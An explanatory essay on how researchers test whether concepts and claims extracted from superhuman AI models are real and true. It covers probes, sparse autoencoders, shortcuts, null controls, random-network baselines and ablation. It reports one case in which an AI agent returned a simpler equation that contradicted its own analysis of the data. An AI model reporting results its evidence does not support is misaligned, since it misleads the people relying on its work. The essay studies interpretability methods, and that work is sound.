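# How to tell whether knowledge extracted from a superhuman model is true

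## What does it mean to extract knowledge from a superhuman model?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems perform particular tasks better than any human expert. Chess programs have done so for decades, and AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence more accurately than specialists do. Such a system may have picked up regularities that no person has noticed. Extracting knowledge from it means studying the system to find those regularities, put them into words and learn from them. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) lists this transfer of knowledge from machines to people among the purposes of interpretability research, which studies how AI models arrive at their outputs. The system's results imply more knowledge of the task than the researchers have, so they cannot simply compare what they find with what they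 already know.

### What makes a model superhuman

A superhuman model outperforms the best human experts on a defined task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a widely used scale of AI capability that similarly reserves the level "superhuman" for systems that outperform 100% of humans. Convincing cases, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), include Deep Blue (which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997), later programs for Go and shogi, and AlphaFold.

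A model is superhuman at a particular task, compared with particular people under particular conditions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports an AI system that beat physicians at diagnosing difficult published cases, but the physicians were generalists working without a search engine, so the result is little evidence of how the system compares with specialists who can look things up. A model can also be superhuman on average and still fail in some situations. The Go program KataGo plays far above human level, yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents that beat it in more than 97% of games but lose to human amateurs. A model's overall record therefore doesn't establish that a particular claim extracted from it is true, because the claim may come from a part of the task where the model is wrong.

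Superhuman performance does not guarantee that there is anything to learn from a model. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of the self-taught chess program AlphaZero, traces superhuman ability to three possible sources: computing power, a new way of reasoning over existing knowledge, or knowledge that people do not yet have. If a program wins only because it examines millions of positions, there may be no idea behind its moves that a person could use. Schut and colleagues look for the other two sources. Their target is M − H, the part of the machine's knowledge (M) that is not in human knowledge (H).

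### From a prediction to a claim

Suppose engineers train a network on chest scans from twelve hospitals to predict which patients will develop heart failure within five years, and it does this better than the best radiologists and cardiologists. Researchers then study the network and extract the claim that a fine mottling in the fat around the heart is an early sign of heart failure, one that no textbook mentions.

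That sentence is an extracted claim, a statement about the world that people arrive at by studying a model's outputs, explanations or internal activity. The network's forecast for a single patient is not an extracted claim. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls knowledge implicit when it exists only in a model's parameters or activity, and explicit when people can read it, cite it and test it apart from the model. The paper classes a confident prediction as a judgment and considers it an error to treat one as an observed fact. It also proposes that every piece of explicit knowledge carry its source, the conditions under which it holds, and a note of whether someone observed, inferred or supposed it. By that standard, the mottling claim starts out as a supposition with unknown conditions, since it might hold for all adults or only for patients at those twelve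 hospitals.

### Four routes to a claim

The oldest method is to study what the model does. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases in which game-playing systems found effective strategies that expert players had not anticipated, and people noticed them by watching the games. For the heart network, researchers could compare the highest-risk scans with the lowest-risk ones, or use an attribution method, which scores how strongly each pixel affects the prediction. The weakness of this approach is that people tend to pick out patterns they already have names for. Schut and colleagues argue that earlier analyses of AlphaZero's games had this problem because they examined M in terms of H.

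A second possibility is to ask the model what it knows. Language models can answer questions about their own reasoning, and *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes using them as teachers to help people keep up with superhuman concepts. It is uncertain whether a model has any special access to its own workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence and finds it mixed. Models sometimes detect a concept that researchers have injected into their internal activity, but in one experiment they predicted their own randomness setting no better than they predicted other models' settings. A network that only reads scans cannot answer questions unless someone attaches a language model to it, and then either model could be wrong.

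The remaining routes examine the model's internal computations. A neural network computes in layers. When it processes a scan, each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations. If a layer produces a thousand activations, each scan becomes a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and researchers can study how different patients' scans are arranged in that space.

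A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to read a property from these activations. A radiologist labels a few thousand scans as mottled or clear, and the probe learns one weight for each of the thousand activations so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. If the probe also works on new scans, the activations carry information about mottling. The probe's accuracy does not show whether the network uses that information.

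A concept vector is a direction in the space of activations that researchers take to represent a concept. The probe's weights supply one. Another common recipe subtracts one average from another:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{mottled}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{clear}),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations for a scan. The product $v \cdot h$ then measures how strongly the concept is present in a new scan. Researchers can also add a multiple of $v$ to the activations and watch whether the predicted risk rises, which gives some evidence that the direction matters to the output. All of this assumes that networks store concepts as straight directions. Barez and colleagues regard that as a useful approximation in some settings and list a good number of counterexamples.

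Anyone who trains a probe must already have the concept in mind, which is a serious handicap in a search for the unknown. Reading the activations one number at a time does not help much either, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to split activations into more legible parts. Its first half, the encoder, expands the thousand numbers into a much longer list $z$, say 16,000 entries, nearly all of them zero for any given scan. Its second half, the decoder $D$, rebuilds the original thousand from the few entries that are not zero. Training minimises

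$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many entries at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each entry in the long list is a feature with its own direction in the space of activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applies the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model. The autoencoder is trained without labels, so a feature may isolate something that has no name. A person or another model then has to name it, usually by looking at the inputs on which the feature is most active.

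### How an extracted claim can fail

An extracted claim is two steps removed from the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes the model as an approximation of the phenomenon and the explanation as an approximation of the model. Either approximation can be wrong, and people can introduce further errors when they put the result into words or select it from many candidates.

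An extraction artifact is a pattern that the extraction method or chance produces and the model does not use, so the extracted claim is false as a description of the model. Suppose the mottling probe scores 85%, and almost as well on a copy of the heart network with random weights. Nearly any network preserves the texture of a scan, so the probe can detect the mottling whether or not the forecast depends on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects reports of attribution maps, probes and sparse autoencoders producing plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

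Trained networks can mislead in the same way. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment on UNI, a model that reads images of tissue. A classifier could tell from UNI's activity which hospital a sample came from, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.948. (The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.) Filtering out the hospital information lowered this to 0.579, but lowered the AUC for disease only from 0.982 to 0.961. UNI's recognition of disease therefore depended little on recognising the hospital, even though its activity contained that information.

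A model error is the opposite problem. The model does rely on the pattern, but the pattern is false of the world or holds only in the training data. Suppose three of the twelve hospitals are heart centres with sicker patients, and their scanners use a sharper image setting that makes fat look mottled. Mottling then predicts heart failure across the whole collection. The network uses it, so an accurate account of the network will include it, even though the mottling comes from the scanners. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut, and shortcuts are common in medical imaging. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites networks that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung, although a drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung.

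Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) set out to show how easily this happens. They trained ordinary image networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoid refried beans or beer. The newspaper Medical Independent (2025) quotes AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The networks had used differences in X-ray equipment and between clinical sites. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, attempts to remove such clues had little success because the networks picked up others.

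People can also misread a sound result. Suppose the heart network responds to tiny calcium deposits in the vessels that cross the fat, and these deposits do precede heart failure. The researchers look at the twenty scans on which the feature is most active and write down "mottled fat". The network is right and the feature is real, but cardiologists who rely on that description will study the wrong tissue. Hill warns against "presuming that the model 'sees' the same way we do". The risk is greater when the finding is more novel because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a concept inside a network may not have any natural human description.

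A claim can also look good only because researchers tested so many candidates. If they test 16,000 features against later heart failure and keep those that pass at the usual 5% level, about 800 will pass even if none has anything to do with the disease. Mottling could be one of the 800. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 demonstration of this problem, in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they had deliberately not corrected for testing many regions at once. Chance can enter at either link. A feature may match mottling by luck, or the network may really use mottling, which happens to go with heart failure only among these patients. Readers can't tell this from the wording of the claim, so they need to know how many other candidates were tested.

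A claim can avoid all of these problems and still teach nobody anything, because it is true but already known. For example, a cardiologist might recognise the mottling as an inflammation that her field described years ago under another name. This happens often. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) notes that sparse autoencoders applied to protein models have recovered well-established concepts such as binding sites. Some researchers plan for rediscoveries. *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery*, a study of a retinal disease, divided 46,496 scans into 30 clusters with the help of a network, had two independent teams of specialists describe each cluster, and checked how many descriptions matched established signs of the disease. Rediscoveries are evidence that a method can find true things. They are weaker evidence for the method's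 unfamiliar findings, which may be unfamiliar because they are wrong.

### Why the examiner's ignorance matters

Nobody needed a careful study to reject the claim that a taste for beer shows in a person's knees, because nobody believed it. If the model had instead predicted an early sign of arthritis, with the same X-rays, equipment differences and AUC, the error would have been the same but the claim would have sounded plausible. Experts caught the mistake about beer only because they already knew the claim was false.

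Experts would also have had reason to doubt a second result. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reports a network that predicts a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye with an AUC of 0.93, although clinicians know of no distinct difference between male and female retinas. On 252 photographs from another centre, its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%, which is still far better than guessing. The first network had exploited differences in equipment and clinical sites, while this one kept much of its accuracy on outside data. Specialists would have found both results surprising, so their surprise could not distinguish the two cases. Their knowledge of the retina also does not explain what the second network is detecting.

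Discoveries conflict with or go beyond what experts know, but so do many mistakes. Rejecting every surprising claim would therefore discard the discoveries, while accepting everything a superhuman model seems to support would let in the shortcuts. Expert opinion is still useful. A radiographer might well suspect that a scanner setting explains the mottling, and some claims contradict settled science so strongly that it is fair to consider them very unlikely. But suspicion can only help researchers decide what to check. To determine whether the claim about the mottling is true, they need evidence other than prior opinion, such as results from new patients at hospitals with different scanners.

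How hard it is to check extracted knowledge depends on the field. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because claims about chess are much easier to validate than claims at the frontiers of science or medicine. For heart failure, researchers have to wait five years for the answer. For some questions nobody can observe the answer, so researchers would have to get the model to report what it believes, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge.

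## Why do accurate predictions and a faithful explanation not settle whether a claim is true?

Suppose the researchers studying the heart network have avoided the errors described so far. The network forecasts heart failure accurately at new hospitals, and careful tests show that it relies on mottled fat. Oh and Jin argue that even if the forecasts and the explanation were both perfect, it would not follow that whatever causes the mottling plays a part in the disease.

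### The argument

Oh and Jin write $f$ for the phenomenon, treated as a function from conditions to outcomes, $h^*$ for the trained model and $g^*$ for the explanation. An explanation method $E$ works on the model alone, so $g^* = E(h^*)$. The arrangement is

$$f \longleftarrow h^* \longleftarrow g^*,$$

where each arrow runs from an approximation to the thing it approximates.

Researchers can check both arrows by measuring reliability and faithfulness. Reliability is how well the model's predictions match real outcomes, and researchers measure it by comparing the outputs of $h^*$ with those of $f$. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what the model computes, and tests of it, which the next section covers, compare $g^*$ with $h^*$. A claim about mechanism describes which causes produce the outcome, by what steps, and what would change if someone intervened. Oh and Jin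 call this the structure of the phenomenon. Neither measurement uses this structure, so two models can score the same on both even when only one of them matches the real mechanism, and no weighting of the two scores will identify which one does.

This argument applies only to claims about structure, such as "Inflammation in the fat damages the heart", which describes a mechanism. "Patients with mottled fat develop heart failure more often" describes a regularity, which researchers can check by following more patients. A phrase like "early sign" could mean either, so readers can easily confuse the two.

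### Three cases

Oh and Jin begin with networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained in 2021 to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps, a kind of attribution map, highlighted the markers that show left and right on an X-ray. The maps were accurate, since swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. But the positive and negative images had come from different sources, so differences between the sources correlated with the diagnosis. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals, which revealed the mistake. The maps could not have revealed it, because they highlighted the markers in the same way as diseased lung. To tell the two apart, a person had to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

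Outside data will not always help. The X-rays also contained a clue in how the patient's body was positioned, and part of this clue had the same relationship with the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets. Suppose the same were true at every hospital anyone could reach. A model that relies on posture and a model that relies on signs of disease would then make identical predictions for every available patient. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish the two models, but by assumption no such patient is available. Researchers would have to edit disease into an image without changing the posture, or find a ward that images everyone in the same position. Either would require knowledge about the disease or the hospitals that did not come from the model.

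In the last case there is no misleading clue at all, and the model is right about every possible input. A staircase lamp shows why even this is not enough. The lamp has a switch at the top of the stairs and another at the bottom, with two wires running between them. Each switch connects to one wire or the other, and the lamp lights when both connect to the same wire. Let $a$ and $b$ be the switch positions, 0 for the first wire and 1 for the second, and compare two models of the lamp:

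$$y_1 = ab + (1-a)(1-b), \qquad y_2 = 1-(a-b)^2 .$$

Both $y_1$ and $y_2$ correctly give 1 when the switches agree and 0 when they differ, in all four possible cases. The first is organised like the circuit, with one term for each wire. The second computes a distance between the switch positions, which no part of the circuit does, so a faithful description of $y_2$ would be wrong as a description of the wiring. Cutting the second wire would reveal the difference. Deleting the matching term from $y_1$ leaves $(1-a)(1-b)$, which correctly predicts that the lamp now lights only when both switches are at 0, but $y_2$ has no such term to delete.

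Someone who happened to have $y_1$ would form a true belief about the wiring, but on exactly the same grounds as the person misled by $y_2$. Oh and Jin therefore count the true belief as luck, not knowledge. Having both models would help a little, since their explanations disagree, but it would not show which one matches the circuit.

An engineer could build the right structure in from the start, for instance by allowing only models with one term per wire. A faithful explanation would then describe the real circuit. Oh and Jin accept this, but point out that the engineer supplied the knowledge of the wires when choosing the model's design, so nobody discovered it by explaining the model afterwards. The constraint also leaves finer details open, such as how each switch makes contact.

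### An experiment with known mechanisms

In real science, it is hard to count how often a good prediction comes from the wrong mechanism, because the mechanism is usually what people are trying to find out. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) avoids this problem by using invented worlds, where the mechanism is known. Its benchmark, Synthetic Universes, pairs familiar physical laws with altered versions. In altered gravity, force falls off with distance as $r^{-2.3}$ instead of $r^{-2}$. In altered drag, resistance grows as speed to the power 1.6 instead of in proportion to speed.

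An AI agent, a version of Claude Code with Python tools, receives a table of observations with neutral variable names and must return an equation. A program tests the equation on a continuation of the same motion and on a new motion with a different starting point. The equation passes if its scaled error stays within 0.10. A separate check compares the equation's form with that of the true law. Of the 20 answers the program could read, ten predicted well, but six of those ten had the wrong mechanism.

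| | Right mechanism | Wrong mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted well | 4 | 6 |
| Predicted badly | 3 | 7 |

Most of the six involved altered drag. All five equations for it passed the prediction test, but only one had the right exponent. In one run the agent's own analysis gave an exponent of about 1.54, but the agent returned ordinary linear drag because it was simpler, and that equation passed with errors of 0.023 and 0.084. An equation for an altered pendulum had the wrong form but errors below 0.01, and it failed only when the checker compared it with the true law over a wider range of angles. Both runs used new test data, but the data did not cover conditions where the rival laws differ enough to matter, so more data of the same kind would not have helped.

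The reverse happened with gravity. Four of five equations had an exponent near 2.3, but only one of the five predicted well, perhaps because small errors in the other numbers build up over many orbits. A failed forecast therefore does not prove a mechanism wrong.

Chauhan's experiment is small, with only 23 of 60 planned runs attempted, all with one agent. One of the six wrong mechanisms comes from a group of worlds that turned out to have a design flaw. Only two runs with unaltered laws were complete, so Chauhan does not claim that familiarity with textbook physics caused the errors. The results do show that an agent can predict well with the wrong mechanism, or find the right mechanism and still predict poorly, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens in real research.

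### What a faithful explanation can support

When people present an explanation of a model as a finding about the world, they may mean one of two things. The strong reading is that the explanation describes how the phenomenon actually works, for example that inflamed fat contributes to heart failure. The weak reading is that it describes how the phenomenon might work, as a hypothesis worth testing. Oh and Jin reject the strong reading unless there is further evidence.

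They add that even the weak reading needs some outside support, because a description of the model cannot be used to tell promising features from quirks of the training data. But the hypothesis only has to fit existing theory, agree with evidence from better-understood systems, or be testable on the phenomenon itself. The mottling claim would meet this standard.

Establishing the strong reading takes more evidence of the same kinds. Pathologists could examine the fat for inflammation. Researchers could also give patients a drug that reduces the inflammation and see whether fewer develop heart failure. This would be a consequence test, which checks something that should follow if the claim is true and that played no part in finding the claim. If the drug cleared the mottling but heart failure stayed just as common, the inflammation would look like a by-product. If heart failure became rarer,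 researchers would still have to rule out that the drug protected the heart in some other way. Oh and Jin leave open how much of this evidence is enough.

### Is the mechanism always necessary?

A doctor deciding whom to monitor may not care why the heart network works. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) defends computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if a reliable system produced it, whether or not anyone can follow the computation. Oh and Jin, responding to an earlier version of the view in Durán's *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* (2023), accept it for predictions and object only to extending it to claims about mechanism.

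Durán also asks for much more than accuracy as evidence of reliability, including the scientific knowledge that went into the system and scrutiny by the research community, alongside technical performance. He gives the example of a network that fails this standard, which Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals using about 1,850 identity photographs. It reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not just overfitting. Durán still finds that the network's output doesn't justify believing that anyone is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network's design drew on no scientific account of criminality.

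Without a known mechanism, reliable predictions can also fail in ways that nobody can explain. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, recall that the British navy began giving sailors a daily ration of lemons against scurvy in 1797. The remedy worked, but for more than a century it failed unpredictably. People boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes, without knowing that this weakened the remedy. The failures made sense only after chemists identified vitamin C in the 1930s.

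Sullivan makes a more direct challenge in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. She argues that opaque models can help people understand the world, and that understanding is limited by link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard and a coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, which shows that mild preferences could produce segregation. Years later, studies of real cities provided limited evidence that they actually do. Researchers needed to know whether people behave like the coins, but not how a computer implemented the model.

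Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs of skin, and medical knowledge already connects a mole's appearance with cancer. Another, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records, but may partly track doctors' decisions to order tests. The last guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, where grooming and the conventions of profile pictures offer easy clues. She concludes that the first supports the most understanding and the last the least, a difference that opacity cannot explain.

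Boge and Mosig doubt that a strong link between a model and good evidence is sufficient. AlphaFold2 has such a link, since it was trained on about 170,000 known protein structures, but it predicts a protein's final shape without giving a mechanism for how the protein folds. They think researchers also need to find out which features a model has learned, and then test the resulting explanations like any other scientific explanation.

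Sullivan doesn't think a model must resemble its target either. *Do ML models represent their targets?* uses the example of a photograph with inverted colours, which supports the same conclusions as a normal one for a viewer who knows how to convert it. Similarly, someone can translate "distance zero" in the staircase model $y_2$ as "same wire", but only if they already know how the circuit is wired. Sullivan is therefore close to Oh and Jin on the main point, since both require evidence from outside the model before anyone can say how the world works.

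### Predictive features that people cannot see

People can see mottled fat, but some features that networks use are invisible to them, so researchers can hardly ask whether those features make medical or physical sense. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They used adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. For example, they might alter a picture of a dog until a trained network classified it as a cat, and then label it "cat". They treated a whole training set this way, choosing the new labels at random, so the labels looked wrong to a person.

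A new network trained on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten categories where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% from part of a larger collection, ImageNet. Networks trained normally scored 95.3% and 96.6%. The invisible changes must have carried information that also holds in ordinary photographs. In a harder version, every dog might be labelled a cat, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network trained on those images still classified 43.7% and 64.4% of ordinary photographs correctly.

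Researchers disagree about what these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are real, because truly useful features should be enough by themselves for learning good representations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use no predictive feature and exploit blind spots in one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this possibility.

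Even features that predict accurately may not belong to the things in the picture. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that there is a third category besides signal and noise, which he calls artifacts. A lens flare, for example, reveals where the light source is, but it is produced by the camera and is not an object in the scene. Buckner also used to get migraine auras when cycling through a certain German forest, where sunlight flickered through the trees. During that period, the aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest. Unlike extraction artifacts, the network actually uses these patterns, so a faithful explanation will include them. They also improve its predictions, so reliability checks will not remove them.

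However, a feature that people cannot see is not necessarily an artifact. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. Buckner compares the problem of judging such features with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green before a certain future date and blue after it. Every emerald found so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. W. V. Quine replied that evolution has equipped people to notice useful categories such as green. But human senses did not evolve to deal with protein folding, so his reply is little help there, and a network may predict folding well using categories that no person would think of.

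Buckner wants a theory of the artifacts that deep learning produces, starting with where they come from. Engineers traced checkerboard patterns in computer-generated images to a particular processing step and could then reduce them. Researchers can also train different kinds of network on the same data and see whether a feature recurs, but without a theory they will not know which design choices to vary. Agreement between networks is also limited evidence, since a feature might recur only because the networks share the same data. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks with different designs tend to learn similar features that people cannot see.

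The most informative test is to intervene. For example, migraine medicine would stop Buckner's aura but leave the forest unchanged. If biologists could alter a pattern that a network had found in proteins and reliably produce the folds they wanted, that would be strong evidence that the pattern is not a mere artifact. Scientists in some fields cannot intervene on what they study, and Buckner accepts that they may have to settle for showing that a pattern holds across many different situations.

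## How can an extracted concept be shown to belong to the model rather than to the extraction method?

Suppose researchers have a concept vector for mottled fat and want to know whether the heart network uses it. They can find out without learning anything new about heart failure, because they can run the network, scramble it or remove parts of it as often as they like. The easier tests only rule out chance, while the more demanding ones change the network's computation and measure the effect.

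### Held-out data and scrambled candidates

The simplest check is to test the concept on data that played no part in finding it. A probe with a thousand weights can fit a few hundred labelled scans perfectly by accident, and testing it on new scans will reveal this. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured the problem using deliberately wrong maps between the activations of two language models, scored on the same data used to fit them. On a standard measure of fit, 80% of the wrong maps passed when there were eight examples, and 20% passed when there were 8,192.

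New data do not help if the extraction method produces the same pattern every time. A probe that can read mottling from a network with random weights will also read it from new scans. Researchers therefore add null controls, which are deliberately empty or scrambled candidates that a sound test should reject. For the mottling vector, they could shuffle the labels "mottled" and "clear" before fitting, or substitute random directions. They put $B$ of these nulls through the same analysis as the real candidate and calculate a p-value, for which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the formula

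$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of nulls that score at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

If none of 100 nulls matches the real candidate, $\hat p$ is about 0.01. Twenty nulls are just enough to get below the usual 5% level.

Random directions are easy to reject, so a test that rejects them may still accept a more plausible artifact of the extraction method. For a harder comparison, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two language models but kept some of their parts at or near their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. When a single feature had to identify a known concept, they scored 0.69, against 0.72. With tens of thousands of features, some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

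The closest matches came from autoencoders whose feature directions could move up to about 37 degrees from their starting points, so these nulls still allowed some learning. But a second experiment, on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, supports the same conclusion. Three of four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth found 43%. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the usual scores rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

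### Untrained networks as a baseline

A network with random weights has the same layers and connections as the trained one but has learned nothing. If a method finds the same concept in both, the concept must come from the method, the network's layout or the input data. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to attribution maps. They randomised a trained image network layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared its maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels to more than 95% training accuracy, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

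Plain gradients, which measure how a small change in each pixel would alter the output, changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative contributions, gave almost the same picture of a bird when all the weights were random as when the network was trained. An edge detector, which uses no network, also gave a similar picture.

Researchers still use the weight test, but it ranks methods poorly. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that a map of pure noise passes easily because it is different every time. Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact, so an accurate map should stay partly the same. When they blurred patches of an image and checked whether the output changed as each map predicted, guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients. *Revisiting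 Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that guided backpropagation even passes a modified version of the original test, which uses images designed so that the relevant object is known.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes revised tests that reduce the effect of noise and avoid biased similarity measures. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still runs the 2018 weight test but omits one of its similarity measures because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. A recent reporting checklist, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), treats both 2018 tests as necessary but not sufficient. Calling them necessary needs some care, since a map may change little simply because the randomised network has changed little.

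The same baseline weakens some findings from probes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports on probes that read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, a language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. Much of the information is already present in the words that enter the network, and it survives a pass through random layers. The sentiment probes' accuracy is therefore no evidence that BERT learned to represent sentiment during training, though it may have done so.

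Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the comparison to sparse autoencoders. They compared Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained autoencoders on both versions, then had another language model describe a sample of features and use the descriptions to identify where each feature was active. For the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores on this task.

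In random networks, however, the features mostly responded to one or a few words at every depth, while in trained networks the later layers had broader features. The interpretability scores also separated trained from random networks better in small models, and an earlier study of chess-playing networks found a clear advantage for trained ones. A high score therefore does not show that a feature reflects something the network learned, but comparing against a random network and measuring how general the features are can together provide some evidence.

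### Control tasks for probes

A probe is itself a small learning system, so it may learn a task that the network never solved. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with random labels. They gave each word in the vocabulary a randomly chosen part of speech and kept it fixed, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. No language model has reason to represent such a rule. A probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

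$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe on ELMo, an early language model, identified real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and randomly assigned ones with 71.2%. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The more powerful probe gained almost nothing on the real task but was much better at memorising the random labels. Selectivity can also change which part of a network looks most informative. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second layer's selectivity was 5.4 points higher.

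For the heart network, researchers could label each patient "mottled" or "clear" at random and use that label for all of the patient's scans. A probe that does well on this task has learned to recognise patients, so researchers would have less reason to trust its success at finding real mottling.

Control tasks are still in use, and Barez and colleagues include them in their review of current methods. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that controls score at chance. On one task, they score 50%, while the real probes score almost 100%. Researchers have to design each control to test for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well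 just by detecting position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still beat these controls by an average of 0.284 and 0.263 AUC in two language models.

Random labels are the wrong control when the property being probed depends on the word's identity. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probes for the letters in a word, which do depend on its identity, so it instead tests the probe on words it was not trained on. Low selectivity is also hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that reached 74.48% on random labels. That result would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but a comparison with random networks had suggested the opposite.

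Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that a network contains the information. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes accurately read properties that the model did not need for its task. Similarly, UNI encoded which hospital a tissue sample came from. To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the concept inside the network and check whether the output changes.

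### Removing or amplifying the concept

Steering adds a multiple of a concept vector to the activations, as described earlier. Ablation removes the concept instead. If $v$ is a concept vector of length one and $h$ the activations for a scan, ablation gives

$$h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

The rest of the network then runs as usual on the altered activations. If removing the mottling direction makes the forecasts worse for patients with mottled fat and doesn't change them for other patients, the network was using something along that direction. Schut and colleagues used a form of steering to amplify chess concepts in AlphaZero.

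Interventions need null controls too, because removing almost anything from a network can do some damage. In one test, Korznikov and colleagues tried to edit a single fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. Autoencoders with near-random features scored 0.73, and fully trained ones scored 0.72. Being able to make a specific edit with the trained features therefore didn't show that those features were the network's own.

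Ablation can also miss a concept that the network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, in which a network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two internal units $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit alone changes nothing, because the other still carries the signal, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Setting $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, which shows that $A$ does have an influence.

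An explanation that mentions only $A$ also predicts every ordinary output correctly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this behavioural faithfulness and distinguishes it from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation to match the network's internal steps. Only an explanation that includes both units has explanatory faithfulness.

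### Measuring what a test accepts

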